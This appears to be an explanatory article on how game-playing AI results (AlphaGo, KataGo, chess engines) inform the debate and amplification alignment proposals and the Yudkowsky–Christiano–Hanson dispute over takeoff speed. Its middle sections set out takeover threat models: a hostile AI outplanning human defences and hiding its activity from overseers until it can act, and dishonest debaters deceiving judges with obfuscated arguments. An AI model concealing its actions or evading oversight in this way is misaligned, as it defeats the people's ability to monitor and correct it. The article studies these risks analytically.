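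Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory. After hearing a single argument, a judge who can only make quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class is almost certainly larger than NP and includes working out who wins from a given Hex position on a board of any size. In a small experiment, a program acting as judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters chose them.

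The most serious objection is that an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano (2020) call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible claims, only one of which is false. If neither debater can tell which, an honest opponent who may challenge only one claim has one chance in 1,000 of picking it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose that the opponent instead give a probability for each claim. They prove that an honest debater can then win, but only if the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in those probabilities.

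The guarantees also assume that both debaters play optimally. KataGo played far above human level but still had a weakness that a beginner could have avoided. Self-play could similarly produce debaters that argue very well but miss certain kinds of lie. Debaters could also learn to exploit the judge's biases, which would be another fault in the scoring.

Experiments with language models give the idea limited support. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker language models from 48% to 76%. But the debaters could quote from the story, so part of the gain may have come from the judges seeing some of the text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks. Debate helped weak judges when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but when both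 had the same information, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

### Amplification and AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and Capability Amplification* (2017), Christiano compares his other proposal, which does not use a contest, with the way AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. He uses "amplification" for the step from the network's quick guess at a move to the better move that tree search finds.

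In his proposal, a person takes the place of tree search. The person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. The assistant then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person can answer harder questions with the improved assistant.

Christiano prefers this to ordinary reinforcement learning because it needs no score for the final result. If every round makes the assistant more capable while preserving its intention to help, the final assistant should be very capable and safe, even on questions that no person could mark.

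But the results of finished games corrected AlphaGo Zero's network when the search and the network shared a mistake. Amplification has no equivalent, so small errors could accumulate. If an answer depends on 100 smaller answers, each independently correct 99% of the time, all 100 are correct only 37% of the time. People may also be unable to divide some hard questions into easy pieces, since some insights may require one mind to consider the whole problem.

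Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The system learned them without seeing the correct answers, and only modestly more slowly than a system that did. However, a simple program took the person's place, and the researchers already knew how to divide each task into steps.

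## What the results are taken to show about advanced AI

The debate and amplification proposals take their training methods from game programs. Other writers use the programs as evidence about how far and how suddenly AI could surpass people.

### Is human ability a ceiling?

A program that trains on wins and losses improves whenever it finds a policy that wins more often, regardless of how strong the best human is. If it is possible to play better than the best human, the same process that brought the program to human level can also take it further. Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before AlphaGo's first game against Lee, that human level is not "a magical stopping point". One of his examples was Atari video games, where programs were close to human performance only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016 their average score was about 600% of the human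 reference level.

Chess has the longest record. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, rates a 1957 program at about 800, a beginner's level. In 2006 the engine Rybka reached 2,902 on the Swedish computer chess list, while the highest-rated human, Kasparov, had 2,851. By July 2020 the best engine had 3,558. Engines therefore gained about 43 points a year until they passed the best human rating and about 47 a year afterwards. Both rates are rough, because the early figure comes from a chart that gives no source, and people and engines have separate rating lists. But progress does not appear to have slowed at human level. In Go, *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, though that figure depends on a long chain of matches between programs.

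The argument doesn't apply to every task. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can do better. The training method matters too, since a network that only imitates people gets no reward for finding better moves.

General models have also surpassed human ability where they had plenty of results to train on, but surpassing it in one field did not mean they surpassed it in another. They learn first from human text and then from answers that a program can check. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, yet models from a few months earlier played chess no better than a good club player, even when they could choose from a list of moves.

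### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster if you are too weak a player to tell their moves apart. You would make the same guess about the next move whichever of them was playing. But you would still expect Kasparov to win the game, and that prediction could turn out wrong.

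If you can narrow each of Kasparov's moves down to three equally likely candidates, 40 moves still leave $3^{40}$, or about $10^{19}$, possible sequences, so you have practically no chance of guessing the whole game. But you can still have confidence in him because of his record. If his rating is 400 points higher than his opponent's, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of 0.91. Both forecasts can be right because a vast number of different sequences end in the same result. Someone who picked at random from your three candidates would be just as hard to predict, but you would expect that player to lose.

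People who worry about advanced AI apply the same reasoning to defences, and conclude that blocking the plans people foresee is not enough. Suppose defenders block every plan they can think of that a hostile AI might try. If the AI is better at planning than they are, it may well find one they missed. They can't say which plan that will be, because if they could, they would have blocked it.

This argument depends on several conditions that chess meets automatically. The rules of chess give the players opposite goals, but anyone making the argument has to show separately that an AI would want something people need to prevent. Chess ratings also predict results in the same game they are based on. There is no record of contests between an AI and a whole society, and skill at one task can be a poor guide to skill at another, as the very different rankings of language models at chess and poker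 show. The starting position also matters, since even a superhuman engine loses if it starts with few enough pieces.

Some defences also work without anyone foreseeing the opponent's plan. A novice with a complete table of replies for noughts and crosses can't lose, and the checkers proof gives the same guarantee for a much larger game. This is possible because the rules determine every legal move. Nobody can draw up such a table for the real world, but some measures, such as cutting the power, would stop many plans, including ones nobody had foreseen.

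The AI might be able to keep people from using such measures in time. In an online debate with Christiano about the pace of AI progress, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to wait, while one that could hide everything would act (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). People might then see no warning, unlike a chess player, who can always see the whole board.

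Ratings can also mislead when the weaker side has prepared to exploit a particular weakness in the stronger one, as the cyclic attack on KataGo showed, though finding that attack took a lot of computation.

The argument shows that preparing only for the plans one can foresee is a weak defence against a better planner, but not that every defence would fail.

### From below professional level to far above it in two years

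Takeoff is the period when AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky has long expected takeoff to be very fast, mainly because an AI that improved its own design would be better at improving it further. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that Go shows such rapid progress doesn't even require self-improvement. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that the contest was no longer interesting. Human engineers achieved this by improving and simplifying the design. Yudkowsky adds that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

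He also contrasts the three days that AlphaGo Zero trained with the centuries people took to learn the game. Much of this difference comes from how quickly the program can play. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days, whereas a commenter on the essay assumed that a serious player plays about 44,000 in a lifetime. Measured in games, the program learned far more slowly than a professional, although professionals also learn from books, teachers and practice problems. Calendar time still determines how much warning people get, but a program can learn this quickly only in tasks that it can practise at high speed.

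### How long programs took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky's two years start just below professional level. The same history looks slow if one starts from beginners instead. The table gives estimates from AI Impacts. The chess figure comes from the study above, and the Go figure from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) covers StarCraft, and AI Impacts (2020) summarises the other two.

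| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Above the best human | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner | Above the best human | More than 30 |
| Checkers | Beginner | Above the best human | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional level | About 21 |
| Classifying images | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

Grace dates the end of the crossing in Go to 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May, and in October DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had beaten the version that played Ke 89–11. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 360 points, so AlphaGo Zero would be stronger than Ke as long as the May version could win more than 11% of games against him. This assumes that Elo differences can be added across opponents, but the margin is so wide that there is little doubt about the date. The starting date is much less certain, because early programs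 seldom played in human tournaments and their strength is partly guesswork.

These crossing times count against another of Yudkowsky's arguments. He holds that the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, so an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might pass from average person to Einstein almost overnight. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander (2017) writes that he found this convincing, and had used Go as an example, until he saw Grace's data.

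Alexander considers several ways to reconcile the two. One is that human brains may be so badly suited to chess that the worst players are about as bad as anyone can be. He compares people playing chess to a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it only runs Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of blocks inside the game. The wide human range in chess would then be weak evidence about tasks that brains evolved to do. But driving seems closer to such a task, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers.

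Another of his explanations is that programs are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall results stay within the human range for a long time. He still finds it surprising that the average would fall there so often. The explanation fits some later results. KataGo, for example, could beat any professional in an ordinary game of Go but lost rings of stones that a beginner would have saved.

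How fast progress looks also depends on how it is measured. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) argues that exponential improvements in computers and algorithms sometimes produce less than exponential improvements in performance, citing chess Elo ratings, which rose almost linearly for decades. Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in quality. Both descriptions fit the same curve, because each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

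### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Whether AlphaGo broke the trend depends on which trend one extends. Brundage reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would surpass people in four years, which was about a year off. Progress then slowed, so the same method applied in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. Progress picked up again shortly before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, as other programmers also began to use neural networks.

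AlphaGo had far more hardware than its rivals. Brundage points out that with 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest version had 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. Historical charts of Go programs combine results from very different hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that its data include both an event played on two-core laptops in November 2014 and AlphaGo's match against Fan, played on 1,202 processors less than a year later.

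DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's program. Brundage concludes that it isn't obvious whether AlphaGo departed from a trend that accounts for hardware, data and staff, because hardly anyone had tried to model one. This is a fair correction to claims about a sudden discovery. But it is less reassuring to someone worried about how much warning there will be of advances in AI, since a company can spend much more on a problem without telling anyone.

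AI Impacts' standard measure of a jump is how many years of earlier progress would have achieved the same improvement. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a 2007 jump in computer chess worth just over five years. Much larger jumps are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 37 technological trends and found ten events clearly worth more than a century. AI Impacts isn't convinced by the arguments for expecting a large jump in AI, but it regards the question as open.

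### Jumps in small fields

Christiano thinks that AlphaGo's progress was fast because computer Go was a small field. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he says that jumps like this happen when a large lab takes over from individual programmers, and he notes that one person wrote most of the Go program Zen. He still puts the jump at only a few years of ordinary progress. Big improvements are easier to find where few people have looked. If many companies are already investing heavily, someone will probably have built a slightly worse version of any new system a little earlier.

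Christiano therefore expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That would be far faster than today's growth, but it would give people time to react. Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still put the chance of a faster takeoff at about one in three.

The growth of computing budgets supports part of his explanation. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computation in the largest training runs rose about 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, or roughly tenfold each year. This was mostly because researchers used more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. A lab can increase a small budget tenfold much more easily than an industry can do the same with hundreds of billions of dollars.

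Yudkowsky replies that investment seldom covers every promising idea. Companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with similar backing was trying to build anything like it. He makes the same point about the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which did not come from the centre of the transport industry. He argues that Christiano's view requires everyone to know in advance which path leads to powerful AI.

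He also denies that a slightly worse system must have only slightly smaller effects. He gives the analogy of a nuclear reactor, where a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations if each produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grow to about 22 billion if each produces 1.001. An AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold.

Christiano answers that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. If AI doubled the speed of AI research in a year, again in the next six months, and again in the three months after that, and this pattern continued, all the doublings would fit within two years. His smooth takeoff would therefore also become extremely fast. The disagreement is about how much people would see beforehand. Go can't settle this part of the argument, because none of the Go programs redesigned itself.

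### What has happened since 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the question in November 2021. Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that learned Atari games from much less play. He thought the reported results, if they held up, contradicted Christiano's view, because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into this kind of program. Two weeks earlier, he had mentioned another result as slight evidence in Christiano's favour.

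Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI systems reached the standard in 2025. This counts modestly in Yudkowsky's favour because he gave it the higher probability, though both had thought it improbable. It is weaker evidence of a sudden jump than of fast progress, because AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had come within a point of gold a year earlier.

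Christiano's predictions about coding have held up better. In 2021 he thought Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, was still useless in practice, and he expected coding assistants to improve gradually as investment grew. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. Several competing companies have since released many versions of coding assistants, which have become ordinary tools for programmers.

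Poker shows a similar pattern on a small scale. General-purpose models improved rapidly against GTO Wizard's program between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.3 still lost heavily.

Yudkowsky expects the decisive change when an AI can improve itself or discovers a much more general way of thinking, so steady progress up to now doesn't refute him. Christiano objected that a view that makes few distinctive predictions before that point shouldn't get credit for earlier surprises such as AlphaGo. That seems right, but the same surprises do count against anyone who predicted slow progress in every field.

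### Does a simple Go program say anything about general AI?

AlphaGo Zero also revived a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected powerful AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts that companies across the economy would develop and sell to one another, so that no single project would get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero looked nothing like this. It had one neural network, came from one lab, and became stronger after DeepMind discarded the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries.

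AlphaGo Zero's success is good evidence that specialised human knowledge can become unnecessary, even in a field where people had developed a great deal of it. It is weaker evidence that a single lab can gain a lasting lead on its own, because AlphaGo Zero used residual networks, a design from Microsoft researchers, and within two years Wu had trained a similar program, KataGo, with far less computing power.

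Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool that does a narrow task better than people. Computer science already had many of these, such as programs that sort lists and, for many kinds of prediction, linear regression, but they had not added up to anything close to general AI. Most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He therefore thought that one more tool was little evidence of whether a single system could outperform the rest of the world across the whole economy. The best evidence, in his view, would be how complicated the strongest broad systems turn out to be.

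Before the Lee match, Brundage wrote that DeepMind was finding general methods for building narrow systems, which he distinguished from general methods for building general systems. AlphaZero fits his description well, because the same method produced three separate programs, each able to play only one game.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that DeepMind overstated its claim to have started from a blank slate. The programmers had built in the tree search, the rules and a network structure suited to the board. Marcus concludes that AI researchers should pay more attention to what should be built in.

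He is right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, but this weakens Yudkowsky's point less. Tree search contains no Go strategy, and the same search worked for chess and shogi. A few general components still replaced a large amount of specialised knowledge.

Language models are a better test, because a single model can do many different tasks. In comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made much the same point about GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. A simple, standard design given a lot of computation beat many specialised programs, and a larger version did better still. A year later, he estimated that GPT-3 had been only a year or two ahead of everyone else.

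Hanson wrote in 2017 that at past rates of progress, general AI might take centuries. The models of 2026 make that estimate look much too long. They are also evidence against the idea that every new field needs its own specially built components. Marcus was still arguing in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall and needed to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, and the evidence is partly against him too. AlphaProof, which combines a network with Lean's formal rules, fits his proposal, but general language models also reached a high level in mathematics by reasoning in ordinary text.

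The same models support Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge is important. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they train on checkable answers. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply, arguing that since people pass knowledge on to one another, an AI with a good enough design should be able to absorb it quickly too. He has largely been right about language models, though people had to accumulate the knowledge first.

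The record so far favours Hanson and Christiano, who doubted that one project would leave everyone else behind. In the 2026 game tests, for example, different companies' models led at chess and at poker. But Yudkowsky, in his exchange with Christiano, called the generality of GPT-3 and MuZero "weirdly shallow" and expected that someone might still find a design that generalises as widely as the human brain.
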